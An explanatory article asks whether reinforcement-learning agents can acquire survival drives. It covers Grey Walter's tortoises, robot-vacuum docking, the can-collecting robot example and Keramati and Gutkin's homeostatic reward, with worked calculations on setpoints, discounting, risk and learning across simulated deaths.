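# Can machines learn survival drives from reward?

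## What would it mean for a machine to learn a survival drive?

A survival drive is a lasting motive that leads an animal, or perhaps a machine, to protect itself across different threats and situations. Self-preserving behaviour is a broader term for anything an animal or machine does that keeps it alive or running, whatever the cause. Engineers have tried to build self-preserving machines since about 1950, at first by wiring the behaviour in. Reinforcement learning, in which a program or robot (the *agent*) learns from numerical rewards, is another way to produce the behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether it can also produce the motive.

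Two robots might both return to a charger when their batteries run low, one because a programmer gave it a rule to dock below 20 per cent, and the other because it learned to. The second robot began by trying actions more or less at random. It received a numerical reward after each one and gradually came to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards, until it too reached the charger in time. Someone watching the robots would probably not be able to tell them apart. Their behaviour would diverge only if something changed, such as the position of the charger or the kind of danger they faced.

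### Self-preservation by design

Robot vacuums work much like the rule-following robot. *Autonomous machine for docking with a docking station and method for docking*, a 2005 patent application, describes a simple version in which a processor monitors the power level and starts docking once it falls to a set value or below. *Autonomous Robot Auto-Docking and Energy Management Systems and Methods*, by Cohen, Ozick and colleagues (2017), describes a fuller version for iRobot, the maker of the Roomba. This robot compares its stored energy with a high level and a low level. Above the high level, it continues its task and moves away from the base station if it detects an avoidance signal. Below the high level, it can return to the base, and below the low level, it also cuts its energy use. Two overlapping homing signals mark the path to the base, and the robot stops when it detects contact with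 the charging terminals.

Some robot vacuums learn a map that includes their charging base, but the manufacturer programs them to return there when the battery is low. According to iRobot's *How does my Robot Navigate?*, models with a camera and a stored map keep the exact location of the base, while several older models go back to where they started and look for an infrared signal.

W. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" were an earlier attempt that used no number for "low". Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the first two, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949. Each had a single front wheel for driving and steering, a photoelectric cell that turned with that wheel, and a shell that closed a switch when it hit something. Two vacuum tubes amplified the signal from the cell, and each tube worked a relay that switched the motors. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953), Walter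 called the machine a model of elementary reflex behaviour.

In the dark, the steering motor turned continuously, so the cell swept the room while the tortoise crept forward in loops. A moderate light produced a weak signal that could switch the second relay only after both tubes had amplified it. That relay stopped the steering and put the drive motor on full power, so the tortoise headed for the light. Close to a bright lamp, the signal was strong enough after one tube to switch the first relay as well. The steering then restarted at half speed, and the tortoise veered away.

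Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland (2003) uses archive papers to reconstruct how this was supposed to bring a robot tortoise back to recharge. As the battery ran down, the tubes amplified less. The lamp that had made a freshly charged tortoise veer away could no longer switch the first relay, so the tortoise drove on into the hutch. The charging system held it there until the battery was full, and then the lamp repelled it again. The tortoise's response to light changed without any component measuring the charge, because the light circuit and the motors drew on the same draining battery.

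The scheme is sound in principle, but the evidence that it worked is poor. Photographs show Elsie entering the lit hutch, but Holland found no record of the full recharging cycle succeeding. Walter conceded that most tortoises, if left alone, would run out of energy on the way. In the surviving newsreel, Elsie makes straight for the hutch, but someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for that shot. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a relay-by-relay account of the circuit, adds that neither a restored tortoise nor the modern replicas have shown the effect, and suggests that it may need fine adjustment. It also reprints K. H. Fletcher's rival explanation from 1951, that the weak battery can no longer run the steering motor, so the tortoise fails to turn away.

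On either explanation, the return to the hutch is a hand-coded response, meaning a designer fixed the trigger and the action in advance. Walter wrote in notes from about 1960 that this model cannot learn from experience.

### Learning from reward

The standard vocabulary for the trained robot comes from *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a widely used textbook. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery.

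The *state* is the situation on which the agent bases its choice, here only whether the battery is high or low. The *actions* are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, and, when the battery is low, going back to recharge. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward signal*. It gets 1 for each can, 0 for recharging, and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time.

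The *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much a future reward counts relative to an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards.

Some illustrative figures show how these parts fit together. Suppose that a completed search brings in two cans on average and a spell of waiting brings in one. Suppose also that a search has an even chance of taking the battery from high to low and, if it began on low, an even chance of emptying it. If the robot searches on high and recharges on low, the two values depend on each other:

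V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(high) + 0.5 × V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

Solving the equations gives a value of about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. On a low battery, waiting once before returning to this policy would be worth 12.2, and searching once would be worth 11.3. Recharging is therefore the best choice, even though it brings no immediate reward, because it lets the robot collect more cans later. A learning agent usually starts with rough guesses instead of solving these equations. After each action, it shifts its estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached.

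Changing the discount factor alone can change the best policy. With γ = 0.5, waiting on a low battery is worth 2.0 and recharging only about 1.7. Waiting uses no energy in this example, so the best policy on a low battery is to wait indefinitely rather than recharge.

An *episode* is one run of the agent from a starting state until death, a time limit or a reset. The can-collecting robot has no natural episodes, because a rescuer always revives it. If its engineers ended the run whenever the battery went flat and put the robot back at its starting point, each run would be an episode.

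Other designs reward docking directly. In lecture notes from the University of Auckland, a robot has to learn to dock whenever its battery is low. It receives +100 for any action that immediately connects it to the charger and 0 for everything else. Neither this reward, which tracks contact with a charger, nor the can-collecting robot's, which tracks cans and rescues, directly measures how much energy the robot has.

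### Homeostasis, essential variables and drive

Biology suggests a reward that does depend on energy. Living bodies keep temperature, blood sugar and other quantities within narrow bounds, which physiologists call *homeostasis*. The quantities an agent regulates in itself make up its *internal state*, and the target value for each is its *setpoint*. The simplest mechanism is negative feedback, in which a system such as a thermostat detects a departure from the setpoint and acts to reduce it. Animals also act before any departure occurs. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, the computational neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin (2014) point to animals that eat and drink ahead of need, or shiver at a cue that predicts cold. Similarly, a robot far from its charger must set off while it still has enough energy to get there.

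W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, used the term *essential variables* for the quantities that must stay within certain limits if a system, whether animal or machine, is to survive. Those limits are its *viability bounds*. Battery charge is an essential variable for a robot vacuum, but the fullness of its dust bin is not. Viability bounds differ from setpoints, since a battery at 40 per cent may be well below its setpoint but still well within its viability bounds. A designer can also leave an essential variable out of a machine's controls. Walter's tortoises, for example, depended on their batteries but had sensors only for light and touch.

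In the 1940s, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a bodily need such as hunger creates a *drive*, an unpleasant state of tension that pushes an animal to act, and that whatever action reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. A hungry rat that finds food after pressing a lever presses it again because the food reduced its hunger. Keramati and Gutkin discuss some behaviour that the classical form of this theory could not explain. They made the theory exact by defining drive as the distance between the internal state and its setpoint, and reward as the fall in that distance. This kind of learning is called *homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

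### Behaviour, value and motive

The claim that a robot "learned to survive" can mean at least three things. The most modest is that it learned the *behaviour*. It now goes to the charger when its battery is low, which it did not do before training. Many kinds of learning could produce this, including simple imitation of another robot.

A robot may also have learned the *value* of situations, which is an estimate of the future reward that will follow them. The can-collecting robot learns a lower value for a low battery than for a high one, although no designer entered either figure. Values make behaviour more flexible, because the agent can compare courses of action and change its choice when the estimates change. However, they leave out anything the reward leaves out.

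The strongest claim is that the robot learned the *motive*, which is whatever makes energy matter to it. The can-collecting robot didn't learn this. Energy matters to it because searching uses energy, because it can't collect cans with an empty battery, and because a designer set the reward for a rescue at −3. If the −3 were changed to 0 and γ kept at 0.9, the best policy on a low battery would be to keep searching, which would be worth 14.5, against about 14 for recharging or waiting. The robot would repeatedly drain its battery, since each rescue returns it with a full one. A reward for drive reduction ties the motive more closely to the state of the body, but somebody still has to choose the setpoint and the formula.

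Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as external to the agent, even when it physically takes place inside the robot, because it defines the task and must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. In their framework, an agent learns how to get reward but never what counts as reward. It is disputed whether a motive supplied by a designer can still be the agent's own. For an agent to learn a survival drive in the full sense, energy would have to start mattering to it when it had not before, and continue to matter after the original reward was gone.

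### Four tests

Since both robots dock on time under normal conditions, an experimenter has to disturb the conditions to tell them apart.

The simplest disturbance is to move the charger. According to iRobot, many older Roombas return to their starting position and do not dock if they cannot detect the infrared signal there. The trained robot will also go to the old place at first, find nothing and collect less reward, but over many attempts its estimates and route will change. One of Walter's tortoises would follow the lamp to the moved hutch without learning anything, and a vacuum with a good search routine may find the moved charger sooner than the trained robot does. Finding the charger is therefore weak evidence of a learned survival drive. Gradual improvement over repeated trials is better evidence, but it may show only that the robot has updated a map.

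The experimenter can also stop rewarding charging. This doesn't affect the rule-following robot, which doesn't use a reward. It will keep returning to the dock until its battery is empty, even if the dock no longer supplies current. A robot trained on the Auckland reward will keep docking for a while after the +100 ends, because of its old estimates, and then stop, even though the charger still works and the battery still needs charging.

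Animals show the same fading of a learned response. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared, because the cue had come to trigger a warming response in advance. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. After four such sessions the response had weakened, whereas a fixed reflex would not have developed and then faded in this way.

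A robot with a lasting motive to keep itself supplied with power would behave differently from all of these. It would keep using a working charger even without the +100 reward, and if the current failed, it would look for power elsewhere. But engineers often switch learning off before they deploy a robot. A frozen policy carries on when the rewards stop, so this test can't distinguish it from a hand-coded one.

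An experimenter can test whether the behaviour depends on need by changing the robot's internal state, for example by filling the battery by hand while the robot is on its way to the charger, or by draining it early. The rule-following robot switches behaviour abruptly at 20 per cent charge. The tortoise, if Walter's scheme worked, would also respond to its own charge, so sensitivity to need does not prove learning. The Auckland robot receives the same +100 for docking at 95 per cent charge as at 5 per cent, so unless the engineers withhold the reward when the battery is full, it is rewarded for docking even when it doesn't need to charge. An agent with a drive-reduction reward should respond more strongly as its need grows. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and an outcome that pushes the internal state further from its setpoint counts as a punishment.

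In a harder version of this test, the experimenter lets the agent find a charger while its battery is full, then drains the battery for the first time. An agent that relies only on stored values has never docked with an empty battery, so it may have to learn by trial and error that docking helps. An agent that can work out that the charger would refill its battery could go there at once.

The last test, a new threat, comes closest to the definition of a survival drive, because a drive in the full sense should carry over, at least in part, to dangers that the agent has never met. Hand-coded protection covers the dangers that the designer thought of. Elsie backed away from obstacles but headed for a lighted candle, because its circuit responded to light and had no sensor for heat. A vacuum's docking rule doesn't protect it from water on the floor. The can-collecting robot would learn to avoid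 the water if it lost cans or needed rescuing as a result, but a homeostatic agent that regulated only its battery would have no direct reason to avoid it. Even in animals, the drive carries over imperfectly. The dodo evolved without predators and showed little fear of the humans who killed it. Trial and error is also of limited help with new dangers, because an agent destroyed in its first encounter can't use what it learned.

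## How can an energy level be turned into a reward?

A battery gauge shows a level, such as 35 per cent. To turn that level into a reward, a designer has to decide how much reward a given change in charge should produce. Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction theory gives a formula for this.

Keramati and Gutkin published the definitions in 2011 in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, three years before their fuller article. They note that George Konidaris and Andrew Barto had already used differences in drive as a reward in 2006. Keramati and Gutkin added a general formula for drive and a proof about how an agent behaves if it collects as much of this reward as it can.

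### From level to drive to reward

The formula for drive is:

D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H stands for the whole internal state, which may include several quantities, such as battery charge and motor temperature. For each quantity, h is the current value and h* is the setpoint. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. To calculate the drive, one raises each gap to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. When m and n are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the setpoint, so a robot that is 30 units away on one quantity and 40 on another has a drive of 50. (The 2014 article gives m = n = 1 for this case, which is a slip.)

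The reward for an action is the resulting fall in drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a robot regulates only its battery, with a setpoint of 80 per cent, and its drive is the square of the gap between its charge level and the setpoint (n = 2 and m = 1). The table shows the reward it gets for a charge of 20 percentage points from three starting levels.

| Charge before | Charge after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
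|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3,600 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 60% | 80% | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 75% | 95% | 25 | 225 | −200 |

The same amount of electricity earns five times as much reward at 20 per cent as at 60 per cent. At 80 per cent the robot has nothing more to gain, which is the formal counterpart of being full after a meal. From 75 per cent, the first 5 points of charge add 25 to the reward and the next 15 subtract 225, so a robot that could unplug itself would do better to stop at the setpoint. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent subtracts 400, and a drop from 40 to 20 per cent subtracts 2,000, although no designer wrote a penalty for a low battery.

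A charge is worth more to a needier robot because the drive squares the gap. If the drive were just the distance from 80 per cent, the charge would earn 20 from either of the two lower starting levels. For a single quantity, the drive is the gap raised to the power n/m, so n must be larger than m for need to increase the reward. Keramati and Gutkin state the full condition as n > m > 1. Their 2011 paper has m larger than n, which would make a charge worth less to a robot with an emptier battery.

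Rats similarly avoid strong salt solutions when their bodies have enough sodium, but drink them avidly after losing sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) fitted the theory to this behaviour. In the model, salt brings a positive reward to a depleted rat and a negative one to a rat already at its setpoint. The model also reproduced how the rats' dopamine response to the taste of sodium grew with deprivation and shrank with satiety.

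Food may not change an animal's internal state until hours after it is eaten. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the animal calculates its reward from an estimate, based on taste and smell, of what the food will do. They support this with an experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Only the animals that drank by mouth learned to peck the yellow key. Their pecking rose as they learned that the key gave water, then fell as they approached the setpoint, and simulated agents using the estimated reward did the same. The estimate has to be right on average, because an agent that overestimates the effect of food can keep eating past its setpoint.

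### Why more reward means less deviation

If the discount factor γ is below 1, a robot cannot earn more reward by repeatedly running its battery down and recharging it, even though the largest rewards in the table come at the lowest charge. This follows from Keramati and Gutkin's main result.

Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The total discounted reward is then:

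(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁, for example, counts against the agent as the end of the first step and in its favour as the start of the next, where γ reduces its weight. Together the two terms make −D₁ + γD₁, or −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, the two D₂ terms make −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting all the terms gives:

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

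or, in shorter notation, D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ D₍ₜ₊₁₎.

The agent cannot change D₀, its starting deviation. Since 1 − γ is positive, it can increase the total only by reducing the last bracket, which is the discounted sum of all future deviations. The policy that collects the most reward therefore also keeps the internal state closest to its setpoint over time, with earlier moments counting for more.

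The equation assumes that the agent's life never ends and that its drive doesn't grow without limit. Keramati and Gutkin's own proof covers finite paths that finish at the setpoint, where the drive is zero. A path that stops anywhere else leaves an extra term, which is one reason an agent that can die needs separate treatment.

Two routes from 60 to 80 per cent show the effect of discounting. In the first, the robot immediately charges by 20 points and then stays at 80 per cent, for a total reward of 400. In the second, it lets the battery fall to 40 per cent and then charges twice, earning −1,200, 1,200 and 400. With γ = 0.9, this detour is worth −1,200 + 1,080 + 324 = 204, so the direct route is better. With γ = 1, the detour also totals 400, because every drive between the first and the last cancels out. The robot would earn the same total even if its battery fell to 1 per cent on the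 way to 80.

Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, and offered this as an explanation of why animals discount. In the peer reviews that *eLife* published for the 2014 article, one reviewer found the argument strange, because an animal whose temperature reaches 45 °C dies and so needs no discounting to deter it from going there and coming back. The reviewer thought the problem arose only within the formalism, and that the unpredictability of the future was a more plausible reason for discounting. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation. It is still true that maximising the undiscounted total of this reward does not keep an artificial agent's battery near its setpoint.

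A reviewer also objected to Keramati and Gutkin's claim to have proved that reward-seeking and physiological stability are two sides of the same coin, saying they had assumed this when they defined drive. The objection is fair, because the algebra works for any measure D that stays within limits, whether or not a low D is good for the agent. The proof does show that an agent can't profit from the reward by repeatedly creating a need and then meeting it.

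The same algebra explains why a designer might reward the change in drive instead of simply penalising the drive itself. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note a connection with *reward shaping*, a way of adding hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. The reward for one step splits into two parts:

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

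Over an endless life, the discounted sum of the part in brackets is always D₀, whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The other part is a small penalty at every step for being away from the setpoint. A designer could use the penalty alone without changing the best policy. However, the bracketed part gives the agent an immediate positive signal when it plugs in at 20 per cent, whereas the penalty alone would still give it a negative number, only a smaller one. The positive signal may make learning easier. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and found that those based on the difference in drive performed best.

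A robot with no other source of reward would do best to stay beside its charger and top up whenever its energy level fell. If its designers also want it to collect cans, they have to add a reward for cans, and reward is then no longer exactly equivalent to stability. In principle, smaller additions have the same effect, such as the penalty Duriez and colleagues gave their simulated rats for approaching and drinking from a spout.

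### Acting before the need arises

The best policy minimises deviation over a period of time, so it can include a small deviation now that prevents a larger one later. Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper gives the example of an animal at its normal temperature that notices a cue for cold and can shiver to warm itself in advance. One time step later, the cold lowers its temperature by a fixed amount, and one step after that its temperature returns to normal.

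Suppose an animal expects its temperature to fall by 2 degrees, the reward at each step is the reduction in squared deviation from its setpoint, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the animal does nothing, it stays at its setpoint, falls 2 degrees below it and then recovers, for a total discounted reward of −0.36. If it first warms up by 1 degree, it is 1 degree too warm, then 1 degree too cold, and then recovers, for a total of −0.19. Warming up by the full 2 degrees gives −0.40. The best choice is slightly under 1 degree, and it approaches exactly half the expected fall as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1, every choice gives a total of zero, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

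By the same calculation, the robot should charge its battery to about 90 per cent before a job that will use 20 points, so that it finishes at about 70 per cent instead of 60. Charging past the setpoint lowers its reward by 100 at first, but the robot more than makes up for this afterwards. This result also depends on squaring the gap. With plain distance, two deviations of 1 degree would be penalised as much as one of 2 degrees, apart from discounting, and the animal would do best not to warm up at all.

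Keramati and Gutkin (2014) tested the idea by simulating the ethanol experiment, in which animals learned to warm themselves at a cue that came before an injection. After the cue on each trial, the simulated agent chose between a response that raised its temperature and doing nothing. Ethanol followed an hour later either way. The value of each choice was the sum of the discounted drive reductions over the next 24 hours. All the agents started without a preference, but they gradually came to choose the warming response because it partly offset the ethanol's cooling and so kept their temperature closer to the setpoint. The temperature drop, averaged over 500 simulated agents, shrank from trial to trial, as it had in the animals. When the cue came without ethanol, the learned response pushed the temperature above the setpoint, which also matches the experiment.

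The simulation shows that a drive-reduction reward is enough to teach an agent when to use a protective response. The modellers supplied the response as one of two options and specified how it changed temperature, so the agents didn't have to discover it. A stronger test would use an action with no built-in link to the threat. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. They contrast this with the theory of *allostasis*, or predictive regulation, which in their account treats anticipatory responses as reflexes.

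Other routes to the setpoint can also begin by moving away from it. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever. An infection disturbs the immune system, and a rise in body temperature adds a second deviation but helps the body correct the first one sooner. An agent that minimised only its present drive would keep its temperature normal and stay ill for longer. Planning can arise in the same way. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), a conference poster, simulated agents that minimised a combination of homeostatic error and movement cost planned ahead when resources were sparse. They did so without any drive-reduction reward, which suggests that the anticipation comes from the goal of keeping deviation low over time and not from how an agent learns it.

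### Risk and competing needs

The shape of the drive function also affects how an agent deals with uncertainty. Suppose the battery is at 40 per cent and the robot can choose between two chargers. One always supplies 20 points, which earns a reward of 1,200. The other supplies either 40 points or nothing, with equal probability, and earns 1,600 or 0, an average of 800. Both supply 20 points on average, but the robot should prefer the reliable one. The first 20 points remove more drive than the next 20, so the chance of a double charge doesn't make up for the chance of no charge. Economists call this preference *risk aversion*.

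Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could move between two compartments, one with a steady supply of energy and one with a variable supply. Both supplied, on average, exactly what the agent used, so its energy stayed close to the setpoint. The agent learned to prefer the steady compartment, where it avoided rare but severe deviations. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this preference protects animals, because a severe deviation may kill them. But the formula contains no viability bounds. It penalizes a large deviation for its distance from the setpoint, even if the agent could survive it, and it penalizes 15 points too much charge exactly as much as 15 points too little.

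When an agent regulates several quantities, one need can reduce the value of satisfying another. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that strong thirst weakens animals' learned responses for food. Whether the formula produces this effect depends on m. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared gaps, so a charge gives the same reward whatever the motor's temperature. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from the battery alone is still its squared gap, but the two needs now interact. A 20-point charge from 40 per cent gives a reward of 1,200 if the motor is at its ideal temperature, but only about 614 if the motor is also 40 units from its setpoint.

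The formula adds together gaps in different quantities, so someone has to decide how many degrees of motor temperature count as much as one percentage point of charge. A different scale could change which need the robot attends to first, even if the setpoints, m and n stay the same.

### Multiplying a fixed reward by need

A simpler method is to multiply a fixed reward by the current level of deprivation. The Auckland robot's +100 for docking could become +100 times the gap between its charge and the setpoint of 80 per cent. It would earn a lot for docking with an almost empty battery and nothing for docking at the setpoint. Several models of motivation before Keramati and Gutkin's used this kind of rule.

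Keramati and Gutkin show that multiplying the size of an outcome by a function of deprivation is a linear approximation to drive reduction. If drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint, the approximate reward is twice the gap to the setpoint times the amount of charge. For a 1-point charge from 60 per cent, it is 40, against an exact reward of 39. For the 20-point charges in the table, it is 2,400, 800 and 200, against exact rewards of 2,000, 400 and −200. The approximation ranks the three charges correctly but has the wrong sign for the last one, because it is based on the need at the start of the charge and doesn't include the effect of passing the setpoint.

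The simpler rule also fails to produce the effects described in the previous section. For a robot at 40 per cent, a guaranteed gain of 20 points and an even chance of gaining 40 are both worth 1,600, so the robot has no reason to avoid risk. If the reward for meeting each need depends only on that need, an overheated motor also does not reduce the value of charging.

Another weakness of the multiplied reward is that it can favour keeping the battery low over repeated charges. Suppose the robot loses 20 points whenever it idles, gains 20 whenever it charges, and earns the multiplied reward only for charging. Starting from 80 per cent with γ = 0.9, it can alternate between 80 and 60 per cent for a total discounted reward of about 3,800. If it first lets the battery run down and then alternates between 20 and 40 per cent, it earns about 9,200, because its battery is always low when it charges.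 Drive-reduction reward reverses the ranking, with totals of about −210 for the first policy and −2,330 for the second, because it also penalises every point lost.

Anticipation is more disputed. According to *incentive salience*, a well-known theory of motivation, an animal learns the value of a cue, and its current bodily state then raises or lowers that value. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this can't explain the ethanol experiment, because the animal's temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so there is no current need to raise the cue's value. One of the *eLife* reviewers disagreed and thought they had reinvented incentive salience, since in the reviewer's view that theory already explains how a learned cue can prompt action without a current need. Keramati and Gutkin say their reply depends on how they read a particular mathematical version of the theory.

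An experiment could help decide between the multiplied reward and the drive-reduction reward. If an experimenter offers a slightly hungry animal larger and larger portions that it must take whole, the multiplied reward predicts a portion's value will keep rising with its size. Drive reduction predicts the value will rise until the portion is just big enough to reach the setpoint, then fall and eventually become negative.

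### Learning the policy and choosing the setpoint

Once the reward is defined, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. The agent has to take account of its internal state as well as its surroundings, because going to the charger is a good choice at 20 per cent charge but often a poor one at 80. A robot that distinguishes 50 locations and 100 levels of charge has to learn about 5,000 combinations rather than 50 locations, and adding 20 levels of motor temperature raises the number to 100,000. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that learning every combination separately becomes impractical, and suggest methods that generalise from one combination to others.

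An agent that relies only on stored values has trouble when its need changes suddenly, as in the test with the drained battery. According to Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper, the best it can do is multiply all those values by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. This is exactly right only if every gap has changed in the same proportion. Otherwise, a rise in hunger strengthens the habit of looking for water as well as the habit of looking for food. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that hunger can energise habits in general.

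All of this takes the setpoint as given. In the 2014 article, Keramati and Gutkin treat the setpoint, m and n as adjusted by evolution. They link a low drive to internal states that are common among members of a species, and a high drive to states that are rare. On this view, an animal inherits its setpoint from ancestors that survived, and during its life learns only how to stay near it. They mention that a setpoint that shifts with experience might help explain drug tolerance, but their model keeps it fixed.

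Researchers who apply the theory have to get the setpoint from elsewhere. Duriez and colleagues inferred it from behaviour. They searched for values of the setpoint, the learning rate and several other parameters that would make potassium solution about a tenth of what simulated sodium-deprived rats drank, as it had been for real rats in a ten-minute test. The fitted setpoint describes the rats' behaviour, but it doesn't explain why their bodies defend that particular level.

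The designer of an artificial agent chooses how its energy level becomes a reward. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025), the agent has a single energy variable with a setpoint of 0. The variable falls by 0.05 at each step and rises by 0.12 when the agent eats, and the agent dies if it reaches 1 or −1. The agent's drive is the square of the variable's distance from the setpoint, and its reward is 100 times the fall in drive. Yoshida also added a small penalty for every action except resting, and the factor of 100 determines how much that penalty matters relative to drive reduction. Without the penalty, the factor would not change which policy is best.

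*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses the same kind of reward, argues that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because the agent's viability depends on them. This narrows the designer's choice of setpoint but still leaves a range. If a robot shuts down below 5 per cent charge, setpoints of 50 and 80 per cent would both keep it running. A setpoint of 3 per cent would lead it to shut down, but the reward would not reveal the mistake. The robot would earn reward for draining its battery towards 3 per cent, and charging from 3 to 23 per cent would bring a penalty of 400.

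## How can an agent learn to avoid death if dying ends its learning?

An agent that learns by trial and error can't learn from a fatal mistake. A mouse killed by a cat can't become warier of cats, and a robot that drives off a pier can't learn to avoid the edge.

Engineers can restart a simulated agent after it dies and keep what it learned. An agent can also respond to warnings that come before the fatal limit, or predict a danger it has never met. A population can become more cautious because its careless members die. When an agent learns from reward, the reward also has to make living more rewarding than dying, and some rewards that look reasonable do the reverse.

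### Learning across resets

When a simulated agent dies, the program resets its body but keeps its learned policy and value estimates, so training can continue over thousands of deaths.

Death affects those estimates through a *terminal state*, which the agent can never leave and which brings no further reward, so its value is zero. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) adds that the step into it can still carry a reward or penalty. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −10 when its battery runs flat. With the simplest learning rule, the first death lowers only the value of the last state before it, perhaps 1 per cent charge in a room with no charger. When the robot later passes from 2 per cent to 1 per cent in that room, the value of 2 per cent falls too. Over many lives, the low values spread back to states from which the robot could still reach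 a charger.

The steps just before death therefore matter most. *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with the video game Pong. While the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle, any move is safe, so the agent learns little. To learn not to miss, it needs data from the few steps before a miss. A simulated agent can collect plenty of this data by failing often.

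Designers also decide what counts as death. In Breakout, an Atari game about knocking out bricks with a ball, the player has several lives, and play continues after a lost life with the broken bricks still missing. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) compared agents that treated each lost life as a terminal state with agents that treated only the end of the game as one. Scores rose much faster in the agents that treated a lost life as terminal, even though this overstated what they had lost. The same change improved results in Seaquest, another Atari game.

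An agent that always restarts never encounters a permanent end. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares such an agent to a person waking from a coma, who can infer a gap in experience from what has changed. If a very low reward follows each restart, the agent will learn to avoid whatever leads to one, but it will have learned to avoid a penalized interruption rather than a permanent end. The difference may not matter in practice, because an engineer can copy the trained policy into a physical robot, which will then avoid the same situations even though its own death would be final.

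Deaths in training can teach an agent how to learn within a single life. In Yoshida's experiment with one energy variable, the agent could rest or try one of three places, only one of which held food. That place gave food 90 per cent of the time, and the food occasionally moved. An agent that started at its setpoint and ate nothing would die after 20 steps. Trying places at random would bring food about 30 per cent of the time, but the agent needed it about 42 per cent of the time to replace the energy it used.

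An agent that received only its current energy level survived for long only when the food stayed in place. An agent that had a memory and also received its previous action as input learned to search again when the food moved. Yoshida froze the networks during the tests, so this agent adapted through its memory, not further training. Horibe and Yoshida (2024) had hypothesised in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* that a network with memory, trained only to maintain homeostasis, would develop both exploration and an implicit model of its surroundings. The experiment supports the hypothesis about exploration but did not test for an implicit model.

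### Warnings before the fatal limit

An animal has only one life, so it has to learn from experiences it survives. Hunger, pain and overheating begin well before the body fails, so the animal can learn from them. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a rising drive serves as this early signal.

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derived a warning signal from the agent's chance of survival. The agent's probability of surviving each step falls as its internal state gets worse, rather than dropping to zero at a sharp viability bound. The chance of surviving many steps is the product of these probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which a reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. The reward at each step is therefore the logarithm of the current survival probability. It is zero when survival is certain and becomes more negative as death becomes more likely.

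Yoshida tested this reward on a simulated agent in a grid of nine squares. The agent's battery lost 1 point per step, food restored 5 points, and poison halved the agent's chance of surviving the step. With no poison, the agent was certain to survive a step at 60 per cent charge, for a reward of 0. Its chance of survival was 67 per cent at 40 per cent charge (a reward of −0.4) and 20 per cent at 20 per cent charge (−1.6). The agent did not know at the start which object was food. Its median survival time grew over thousands of episodes, whereas an agent that acted at random lasted no more than 25 steps. By the end, the learning agent kept its battery near 60 per cent, and the median number of poisonous objects it ate was zero.

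The agent still died thousands of times, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings make deaths unnecessary. But the agent received useful feedback on every step it survived. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) extended the method to agents that learned from visual input, and presented it as a successor to Ashby's homeostat, a machine that searched at random for stable settings.

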